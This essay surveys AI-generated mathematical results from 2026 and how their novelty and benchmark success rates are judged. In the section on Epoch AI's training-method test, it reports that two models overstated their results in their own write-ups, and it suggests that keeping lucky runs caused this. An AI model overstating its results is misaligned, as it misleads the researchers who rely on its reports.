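*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (October 2025) argued that models on their own were unlikely to produce substantive algorithmic advances in the vast, unbounded search spaces of scientific fields. This doubt was common, but the results of the following autumn make it hard to maintain.

The clearest change is in the exponent ω of matrix multiplication, one of the series that METR found flat in August. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release lowered the bound on ω by about 0.12, to 9/4, with a proof in Lean. Applying AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme recursively gives a weaker bound of 2.79. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka followed OpenAI's paper with *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

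On November 24 OpenAI released a 111-page proof that 9/4 is also the lower limit on the exponent of matrix multiplication. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that it came with a partial formal proof. The result contradicts the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2, which would mean that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing them down. A lower limit applies to every possible algorithm, so a system can't prove one by generating algorithms and keeping the best. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The same evening OpenAI published matching upper and lower limits for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The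 upper limit is lower than the number of arithmetic steps in the standard method from the 1960s.

Another algorithm overturned an assumption that researchers had relied on since 1999. In the 3-SAT problem, one has n variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions on three variables at a time, and asks whether any assignment meets them all. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. The exponential-time hypothesis claims that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

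**2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)**

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs that settle for weaker bounds.

Gasarch (2026), a computer scientist, discusses an OpenAI proof in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. The problem is to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four colours are not enough by finding a set of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's model has since proved that five are not enough either. It showed that any five-colouring could be replaced by a better-behaved one, and that no such five-colouring exists. Gasarch had expected a clever search that found a larger set of points. Mathematicians had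 studied these better-behaved colourings before, but Gasarch says that using them to settle the question for all colourings is new.

### Minimum spanning trees

The minimum spanning tree problem is a good test because computer science students learn it. Suppose a company wants to connect n towns by cable and knows the cost of each of m possible links. The cheapest network never contains a loop, since the company could save money by removing one of the loop's links. More usefully, the company can straight away rule out the most expensive link in any loop of possible links.

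Algorithms have to look at every link, so the best conceivable running time is proportional to m. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached this with an algorithm that flips coins:

1. Choose the cheapest link at each town, which is always safe, and merge the towns it joins. Repeat once or twice.
2. Keep each remaining link with probability one half, and find the cheapest network for this random sample.
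3. Discard every link that would be the most expensive in a loop with the sample's network.
4. Solve the much smaller problem that remains.

Step 3 is effective because the sample is random. On average, at most about 2n links remain after this step. If the algorithm instead kept a fixed half of the links, someone could choose the costs so that the kept half gave no information about the rest.

In 2000, Bernard Chazelle came very close to linear time without using randomness. His algorithm has a running time of m times α, where α is the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it is at most about four for any input that could exist. This is as good as linear time in practice, so whether linear time requires randomness was a question of principle. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson calls it a huge, decades-old open problem and says that his wife, the computer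 scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled whether a minimum spanning tree can be found in deterministic linear time, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a statement quoted by Aaronson, they say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

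This is strong evidence about whose ideas they were, because academics have little reason to give away credit for a result that would make a career. It is weaker evidence about how new they are. But specialists had wanted the result, known the tools and failed to get it, as with Claude's bound on the zeta zeros, so it is hard to believe the decisive step was routine.

In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any deterministic method that only compares costs, without knowing how fast that was. If any such method can run in linear time, theirs does too. So people had probably had a linear-time algorithm for 24 years but lacked the insight needed to prove that it was one. A benchmark that timed programs would have shown no progress in 2026, even though the theoretical question was closed.

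### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers works because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. Random data almost never has such a pattern. Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer can still have a large advantage on random data, and they reduced that question to one about polynomials.

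The polynomial p takes a list of bits and returns a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when that bit flips:

**Infᵢ = average of (p(X) − p(X with bit i flipped))²**

In a majority vote among 1,001 people, each voter has an influence of only about 2.5 percent, and this influence falls towards zero as more people vote. The conjecture is that this can't happen to a low-degree polynomial. If p has degree d and variance at least ε, some bit must have influence at least (ε/d) to some fixed power.

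The conjecture is connected to computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after looking at its data T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can look at an influential bit, fix it in the polynomial, find the next influential bit and continue until hardly any uncertainty is left. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, adds that some people built research programmes around the conjecture without caring about quantum computers. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof, which Aaronson publicised in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. They withdrew it after a colleague found a flaw in one lemma.

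In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) proves the conjecture with the power 7. He works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, where he chose the problem and built the system that ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. According to his disclosure, AI models produced all the mathematical statements.

The proof gives each bit a price at every input. The prices must be high enough that flipping any set of bits changes p by no more than the set's total price. Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had already shown that a polynomial of degree d needs a total price of only about d² at each input. The new part begins with functions that only answer yes or no. If the answer is yes for a share q of inputs and the prices never total more than K, then some bit changes the answer with probability at least

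**4q(1 − q)/K²**

For an evenly split function with K = 10, that is 1 percent. To extend this to a polynomial p, the proof applies it to the yes-or-no question of whether p is above a given level, then adds up the results over all levels.

Much of this has a visible ancestry:

| Part of the proof | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|
| Prices with a small total | Agarwal and Ben-David proved this bound |
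| Asking whether p is above a level | Lovett and Zhang proposed this plan in 2023 |
| The inequality for yes-or-no functions | Replaces a conjecture of Lovett and Zhang's that is false as stated |
| A rearrangement of the yes inputs, used to prove the inequality | Adds a condition to a lemma of Reimer's |
| Adding up over all levels | Lovett and Zhang's plan used chosen levels |

Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had shown that their own conjecture would imply the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), an exposition for specialists, describes their work as the most relevant. The model therefore had a plan for the proof, but the plan relied on Lovett and Zhang's conjecture, which is false. Turturean includes a counterexample to that conjecture and an inequality that replaces it. The inequality is the best candidate for a new idea.

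The timeline of the run supports this. Copies of the model first brought in Reimer's lemma and a related inequality from the literature, then looked for a version for prices. The inequality for yes-or-no functions was the first main statement they proposed, but they proved it only after proving two others. They conjectured the result and then built the tools to prove it, which resembles how mathematicians work more than trying methods from a list does. They had a complete proof on the third day, with the power 22, and later improved it to 11 and then 7. As with the zeta result, this account comes from the company that ran the system, and it identifies the order of the proofs in hindsight.

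Aaronson trusts the proof because it has a Lean certificate and experts have read and understood it. But he wrote that he had not yet understood it himself, so he is praising the achievement rather than judging its ideas. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years, and he does not know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), which appeared the same month, uses a 2005 inequality about decision trees in its last steps. Specialists can now compare different proofs and see which steps the result needs.

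### A training method that models did not find

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which models were less successful. Epoch AI took a recent human improvement to model training and asked two models that had not seen it to invent something as good, giving them thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

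The models in this test were older than those behind the autumn's theorems, which explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested here, also matched or beat specialists' methods in Baek's study. The tasks must differ too, most obviously in the resources needed to find out whether an attempt is any good.

| Task | How one checks an attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
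| Cap set in eight dimensions | compare 130,816 pairs of lists | record |
| 4×4 matrices | expand 48 products | record |
| Stock, queues and product choice | run the algorithm on benchmark cases | matched or beat published methods on almost all |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | check each step in Lean | proved |
| New training method | train a model, often several times | 15% and 2% of the human gain |

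A system can fail thousands of times, as FunSearch does, if checking each attempt takes little compute. When each attempt requires training a model, the same compute budget allows far fewer attempts, so the system has to choose them well.

Training results are also noisy, whereas a cap set of 512 lists stays valid however often one checks it. The company Prime Intellect runs agents on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest accepted the agents' starting method at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's own verification rules it passes only at 3,290. That 40-step difference is larger than a genuine 1 percent improvement. An agent that keeps whatever scores best will therefore keep some lucky runs, which may also explain how honest-looking write-ups overstate their results.

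Easy checking is only part of the explanation, since nobody can score half a proof of a conjecture. But mathematics does allow easy partial tests. A system can try a proposed lemma on small cases and discard it if it fails. A proved lemma also stays true in every later argument, whereas an improvement to training may disappear when combined with another improvement or applied to a larger model.

Epoch AI also set a demanding standard. It chose a method that had already succeeded, out of everything many research groups had tried, and compared it with what each model found in a limited number of experiments. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably have fallen short too. In the apple-picking model, the method may have been out of the models' reach, or they may only have stopped picking too early. Spending more on the same models would help show which. A fair test of newer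 models requires a human method that is missing from their training data.

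## Whether the famous mathematical solutions needed new ideas

A few months before Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2 percent of the human gain in Epoch AI's training test, it refuted an 87-year-old conjecture in algebra. Its counterexample fits in a social media post, so anyone can look for the idea behind it. Specialists have also analyzed OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in detail, and are now studying two later solutions in group theory and operator theory. These four cases allow a closer test of the claim that AI has so far only applied known techniques.

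### The unit distance conjecture

The nine-dot puzzle described earlier is a small case of the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. For large n, a square grid with a well-chosen distance gives many more such pairs than a row. On a grid of whole-number points, a point away from the edges has 4 neighbours at distance 1, but 12 at distance 5, because steps such as (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3) all have length 5, and 32 at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance equals one unit turns all of these into unit distances.

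In a larger grid, we can choose a distance at which points have more neighbours, but the number of neighbours rises very slowly. Erdős showed in 1946 that a grid gives at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the exponent must approach 1 as n grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

For arbitrarily large n, OpenAI's model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs at unit distance, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians.

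Complex numbers explain why the grid works well. The point (a, b) can be written as a + bi, and in complex numbers of this form the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, whose distance from zero is 1. Other primes that factor this way, such as 13 and 17, give more numbers at distance 1 from zero, and Erdős's bound comes from using more and more of these primes.

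The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. It used number fields, which are systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. A number in such a system can have several readings. For example, √2 and −√2 obey the same algebraic rules, so one can read 1 + √2 as either 2.41 or −0.41. In the fields that the model used, each number has f readings as a complex number (ignoring mirror images), so it corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates. The simplified proof runs roughly as follows:

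1. Choose a field in which one fixed prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers a separate choice, so the supply of numbers that have size 1 in every reading grows exponentially with f.
2. Collect numbers from the field whose denominators divide a fixed whole number and whose readings all stay within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. There are at most A^f of them, for some constant A.
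3. Plot one reading of each collected number as a point in the plane. Adding a number from step 1 moves a point by exactly one unit, and lands on another collected point unless the first was near the edge.
4. Count the unit distances. Up to a factor of two, there are at least B^f of them, for some constant B.

If n = A^f, then

**B^f = n^(log B / log A)**

If B is larger than A, the exponent therefore stays above 1 however large f becomes. In most sequences of growing fields, the numbers spread out too much for this to work. But in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields in which the numbers don't spread out too much.

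With the constants in the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor n^ε doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. A system like AlphaEvolve, which scores finished arrangements on a computer, could not have detected such a small advantage.

### Why specialists had not tried it

Nearly all the tools had already been published. Hendrik Lenstra had used towers of fields to build error-correcting codes, and other mathematicians had used them to pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had a similar way of making useful numbers out of primes that split. Alon and colleagues identify the growth of f as a new ingredient. A field with many readings is a natural tool for codes and sphere packings, which involve many dimensions from the start, but a much less natural one for arranging points on a plane.

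Most specialists believed the conjecture, so they spent their time trying to prove it. Will Sawin's comment explains another obstacle, which faced anyone who did look for a counterexample. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to pick one larger field and let the points spread further and further out in it. Sawin calculates that this gives Erdős's bound again, to leading order, whichever field one picks. That result gives no reason to expect a sequence of ever larger fields to do better.

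Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree (the degree is twice f here). He thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős's problems, says that to succeed, a person would have needed serious time for the problem, a willingness to disprove it, faith in number fields, and enough knowledge of class field theory to see that existing theorems could complete the argument. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one a month earlier, though nobody had a reason to ask.

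All of this fits the view that models succeed through breadth and persistence, but the model also evidently identified one idea as better than the others. At one point in its reasoning, it wrote that the enormous degree of some algebraic arrangements might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The same feature had put Tsimerman off. Arul Shankar, who read the reasoning, says that the model ran quickly through a vast array of ideas but became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

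Letting the degree grow was therefore arguably a new idea in this setting. The model carried it out less elegantly than people later did, using several primes and a delicate argument to control them all. Sawin noticed that one prime is enough. Wood also points out that OpenAI's paper failed to cite closely related work.

### A counterexample that a reader can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller formulated in 1939, concerns maps that take several numbers and return the same number of polynomials in them. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches volume near each point. The map can be reversed near any point where the determinant isn't zero. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* explains that the conjecture amounts to the claim that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, the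 whole map can be reversed.

With one variable this is easy to prove. The determinant is just the derivative, and a polynomial whose derivative is never zero is a straight line, at least over the complex numbers. With more variables nobody could find a proof or an exception. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to attack the conjecture on the day of the football World Cup final in July 2026. Egan (2026) gives the resulting map, which takes x, y and z to these three outputs:

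**First: y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³**

**Second: 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y**

**Third: 2x − x³z − 3x²y**

To check the counterexample, one first computes the determinant. This takes nine derivatives, but they are short at points where x = 0:

| | Derivative in x | Derivative in y | Derivative in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second output | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
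| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A determinant adds and subtracts products that use one entry from each row and column. The only such product here without a zero is 1 × 1 × 2, which has a minus sign, so the determinant is −2. At other points the derivatives are longer, but every term that contains a variable cancels, leaving −2.

A symmetry shortens the calculation. Replacing x, y and z by x/s, sy and s²z multiplies the three outputs by s², s and 1/s, and leaves the determinant unchanged. If x is not 0, taking s = x turns the first coordinate into 1, so it is enough to check the points with x = 0 and x = 1. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of code for doing the calculation by computer.

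The remaining task is to find two points with the same image. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term except z vanishes. Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 both equal −1/2, so the outputs are

**First: 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4**

**Second: −27/8 + 39/8 − 3/2 = 0**

**Third: 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0**

The map sends both points to the same place, so it has no inverse. It also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) there, as follows from the symmetry with s = −1. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

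Other people had verified the formula before the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) soon added a formal proof in Isabelle, a system similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map.

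It is much harder to say whether the formula contains an idea. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a commenter who suggested in 2017 that a smart undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample one day. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties to explain which products of x, y and z appear in the map, but could not explain the coefficients.

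Someone could have found the formula by considering only maps with this symmetry, which leaves far fewer coefficients to choose, and then solving for a constant determinant. Restricting the search this way would be a modest idea. But the formula would look the same if Claude had reached it by trial and error, so it is poor evidence of which method Claude used. The Jacobian result is the clearest example of a famous new result that came without an explanation.

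### A group that permutations cannot approximate

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, like the moves of a Rubik's cube. Permutations, which rearrange a finite set of objects, are the most concrete example. In 1999 Mikhail Gromov introduced the property now called soficity. The Rényi Institute (2026) defines a group as sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy.

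Whole numbers under addition are a simple case. One can represent "add 1" as a step around a clock face with a million positions. Sums of small numbers then come out correctly, and errors appear only with numbers large enough to go all the way around the clock. For other groups, the permutations may have to break the group's rules at a few positions, but if the group is sofic, the share of such positions can be made as small as one wants.

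In August 2026, OpenAI's Astra model found the first known group that lacks this property. MathWorld identifies the group as the invertible elements of the binary Leavitt algebra over the field with two elements, 0 and 1. One copy of this algebra has the same structure as two copies side by side. A nonempty finite set can never match two copies of itself, so the group was a reasonable candidate. A proof still has to rule out every approximation, including those that break the rules at a few positions.

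According to the Rényi Institute, Astra's proof relies on two earlier results, one by Gábor Kun, a researcher at the institute, and another by Kun and Andreas Thom. The new part was finding a group to which such results could apply and supplying the connecting argument. In the unit distance proof, too, existing theorems supplied much of the argument once someone had asked the right question.

Other mathematicians have made more use of this result than of the Jacobian map, and are already adapting the models' arguments to new groups. According to MathWorld, Kun and Thom have strengthened one of its arguments, and Fournier-Facio has produced a non-sofic group that can be described with finitely many symbols and rules. Sandhu and Thom have announced a non-sofic group that is also hyperbolic, meaning that its large-scale geometry resembles that of a negatively curved surface. Their construction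 began as an AI-generated argument, which Thom reworked, and it uses ingredients from another OpenAI result.

It is less certain that all the ideas were Astra's. Thom has publicly questioned whether OpenAI trained the model on his private ChatGPT sessions, and says the company gave him a misleading answer. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts when Notebookcheck published *Plainly dishonest*. As with the Navier–Stokes dispute, outsiders cannot settle this from the proof. If Thom is right, he may already have known some of the steps that are new to the literature.

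### An operator with no invariant subspace

A linear operator moves every point of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. For example, the operator that takes (x, y) to (2x, 3y) keeps points on the x-axis on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. With complex numbers, every operator on a space of finite dimension (two or more) has an invariant line. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

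Mathematicians proved that large classes of operators have nontrivial invariant subspaces, first in 1954 and then in 1973 with a much broader theorem by Victor Lomonosov. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof for all operators in 2013, then withdrew it after a gap was found. Per Enflo, who had helped to show in the 1980s that some operators on Banach spaces have no such subspace, claimed in 2023 that every operator on a Hilbert space has one. *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* (Brownlowe, 2023) describes Enflo's paper as 13 pages long with a single reference. His claim contradicts the theorem that Claude has now proved in five pages.

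Claude's operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Each of these is nilpotent, meaning that repeating it often enough sends everything to zero. For example, the shift that takes (a, b, c) to (0, a, b) gives zero after three repetitions. Each stage of the construction adds new blocks and makes small changes, so that the operators converge. Every operator in the sequence has invariant subspaces, as it must in finite dimensions, but Claude proved by contradiction that the limit has none.

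The paper explicitly traces part of the method to a result OpenAI released in October on hyperinvariant subspaces. These are subspaces that the operator T and every operator that commutes with it (gives the same result in either order) map into themselves. Constructing an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces is easier than constructing one with no invariant subspaces, because the first can still have invariant subspaces. Claude read OpenAI's construction on November 5 while working on the problem and had its own proof by November 14.

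OpenAI's operator keeps its blocks apart with projections that commute with it. Claude could not copy this step, because if a projection P commutes with T, then T maps the range of P into itself, which makes the range an invariant subspace. Claude instead linked copies of the same block by small perturbations. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, likewise describes the general block method as borrowed and the way the blocks interact as new.

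This coupling is the best candidate for a new idea in the paper. It replaced the one part of OpenAI's method that made the stronger result impossible, and specialists had not found it in several decades of work. Nobody has yet had time to search thoroughly for earlier uses. People can at least follow the argument. Go Check Yourself notes that within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a full walkthrough of what he calls the coupled-block construction.

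### Comparing the solutions

The table adds the three other famous results, which earlier sections describe.

| Solution | Form | Main known ingredients | Best candidate for a new step | Joins distant fields? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | construction | towers of number fields | letting the degree grow in a plane problem | yes |
| Jacobian | counterexample | polynomial algebra | unknown | no |
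| Non-sofic group | construction | theorems of Kun and Thom | the choice of group and the connecting argument | neighbouring fields |
| Zeta zeros bound | proof | Montgomery's total, counting squares | using the two together | no |
| Navier–Stokes | construction | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach | unclear | no |
| Riemann hypothesis | proof | Stepanov's method, theta lifts | the long chain of lifts, if specialists confirm it | probably |
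| Invariant subspace | counterexample | OpenAI's block construction | coupling the blocks | no |

Five of the seven are counterexamples or constructions, but they differ greatly in what the model had to prove. Anyone can verify the Jacobian map by putting numbers into it, but showing that a group has no approximation by permutations, or that an operator has no invariant subspace, required a general proof about the object the model had built. The list is also a selection of famous problems, and counterexamples made up only about a fifth of OpenAI's October release.

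Surprisingly few of the solutions depend on a link between distant fields. The unit distance proof clearly does, and the Riemann proof probably does. The zeta zeros bound and the invariant subspace paper stay close to work that specialists in the same field were already reading. Wide knowledge can't fully explain these successes, because the relevant specialists had most of the same knowledge.

None of the seven has yet introduced a concept that mathematicians use across many problems. The closest are the arguments about non-sofic groups, which people have extended to other groups, and OpenAI's block construction, which another company's model adapted to a harder problem within about a month. So far, each method has been used only within its own subject.

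Epoch AI's statement that AI has applied known techniques is therefore accurate in that most of the tools were known and the models developed no new theory. It is misleading if "applied" suggests that the work was routine. In at least three cases (unit distances, the zeta zeros and invariant subspaces), the known tools did not solve the problem until a model found a step that specialists had missed or avoided.

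### How experts decide that a technique is new

Experts usually begin by looking for precedents, and whether they find one depends on how broadly they describe the step. Using a tower of number fields has been a known technique for decades, but using one to place points in a plane was apparently new in May 2026. Sceptics and enthusiasts can always choose the description that suits them, so it helps to ask how much guidance an expert would have needed to get from the old technique to the new use.

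Gowers, in his comment on the unit distance proof, describes a way to make this more precise. He and his colleagues would measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

**2^k + t**

The hints are weighted exponentially because an expert without them could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests three hints: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin told him that the third hint would help a lot but probably wouldn't reduce the rest of the problem to an exercise.

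Suppose, for illustration, that the hints were worth 1, 4 and 10 bits. An expert would then have 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, combinations to try. But "look for a counterexample" is worth more than one bit to someone who firmly believes the conjecture. If experts gave the conjecture a 1 in 16 chance of being false, that hint would be worth four bits, and the number of combinations would rise to about 262,000. Gowers accepts this correction for surprise but still guesses that the total is fairly small.

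He compares the proof with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's near-complete solution of the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have. He suspects that their proof would have needed a much longer set of hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious link to the question. He admits this is speculation, and nobody has measured how long a set of hints either proof would need. Hints are also easier to write once the answer is known. Tsimerman warns in the same collection that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

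A new technique should also solve other problems. Guth and Katz's tools did, which is largely why mathematicians regard them as a major advance. Sawin tried to extend the unit distance argument to the two most closely related problems, the distinct distances problem and the unit distance problem in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. Bloom nevertheless expects number theorists to look at other questions in discrete geometry, now that they have learned their methods apply more widely there than anyone suspected.

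This test can take years. Daniel Litt compares the unit distance proof to Zeev Dvir's solution of the finite field Kakeya problem, which also answered a well-known question with a short, clever argument. Dvir's proof uses only elementary facts about polynomials, and at first it settled one problem. Guth and Katz later built on its method to attack the distinct distances problem.

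## How often models succeed on problems chosen in advance

Famous solutions are a poor guide to how often models succeed, because most people hear about a problem only after a model has solved it. If a company announces ten solutions, its model may have attempted ten problems or ten thousand. Willison asked how many failures OpenAI's August announcement left out, and the same question applies to nearly every famous result.

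In its October release, OpenAI reported 372 full or partial solutions out of about 4,000 problems, a solve rate of 9 percent. The rate is 6 percent counting only the results that OpenAI classes as complete. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45 percent. The model is unlikely to have become worse, so the problem lists or the budgets probably differed.

A fairer test fixes the list of problems before anyone tries them, gives every model the same budget, allows no human hints and reports every attempt. Fixing the list lets readers see the failures. The budget matters because someone who can keep paying until a proof appears will usually look successful. Tao made similar criticisms of the existing evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, and Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to address them. HorizonMath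 and First Proof also fix their problems in advance, but HorizonMath covers only answers that a program can check, and First Proof has ten questions at a time.

### Sixty-eight hard Erdős problems

In August 2026, 652 of the Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website were still open. From these he chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult, including a problem only if a solution found by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

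Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of a pair of numbers from a set of n different whole numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the sums 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that there must be at least about log n such primes, and Erdős later asked for a proof that their number grows faster than that. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n.

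Epoch AI then gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different setup, and Astra solved three more problems. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, colouring graphs that are almost two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, primes dividing sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
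| 1, sets with distinct subset sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, trees inside graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, growth rates in graph theory | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n positive whole numbers with this property is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the second example the fraction is 7/16. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

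Tao's figures don't show whether a model has the same small chance of success on every attempt or can solve only particular problems. The repeated attempts help answer this. Of the 192 attempts in the table, 14 succeeded, or 7 percent. If every attempt had a 7 percent chance, the odds of six successes in six attempts at a given problem would be about one in seven million. Astra's chances therefore differed greatly between problems, and it could solve two of them almost every time.

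More solutions appeared after August, and by October 29, 17 of the 68 problems (25 percent) had been solved. Epoch AI credits OpenAI's October release with many of them. The 25 percent isn't comparable with Astra's 3 percent because it includes solutions by anyone at any cost, but it shows how quickly a list of hard open problems can go out of date.

### How uncertain two out of 68 is

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving each problem of this kind. The chance that it solves exactly k of them is

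**C(68, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(68 − k)**

where C(68, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems from 68. If p were 0.36 percent, the model would solve two or more problems only 2.5 percent of the time. If p were 10.2 percent, it would solve two or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for Astra's success rate therefore runs from about 0.4 to 10 percent, which is a very wide range.

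The same calculation for a model that solved nothing gives a range from zero to about 5 percent. These ranges overlap, so the scores of 3 and 0 percent alone do not show that Astra was better than the others. The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, for less than $300 per attempt, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs.

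The interval is somewhat too narrow because the problems are not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairs all have different sums, and one new insight about these sets might solve several of the problems at once. The interval also applies only to problems like the ones Bloom would choose. Epoch AI warns that Erdős problems are not a sample of all mathematics.

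### Less famous conjectures

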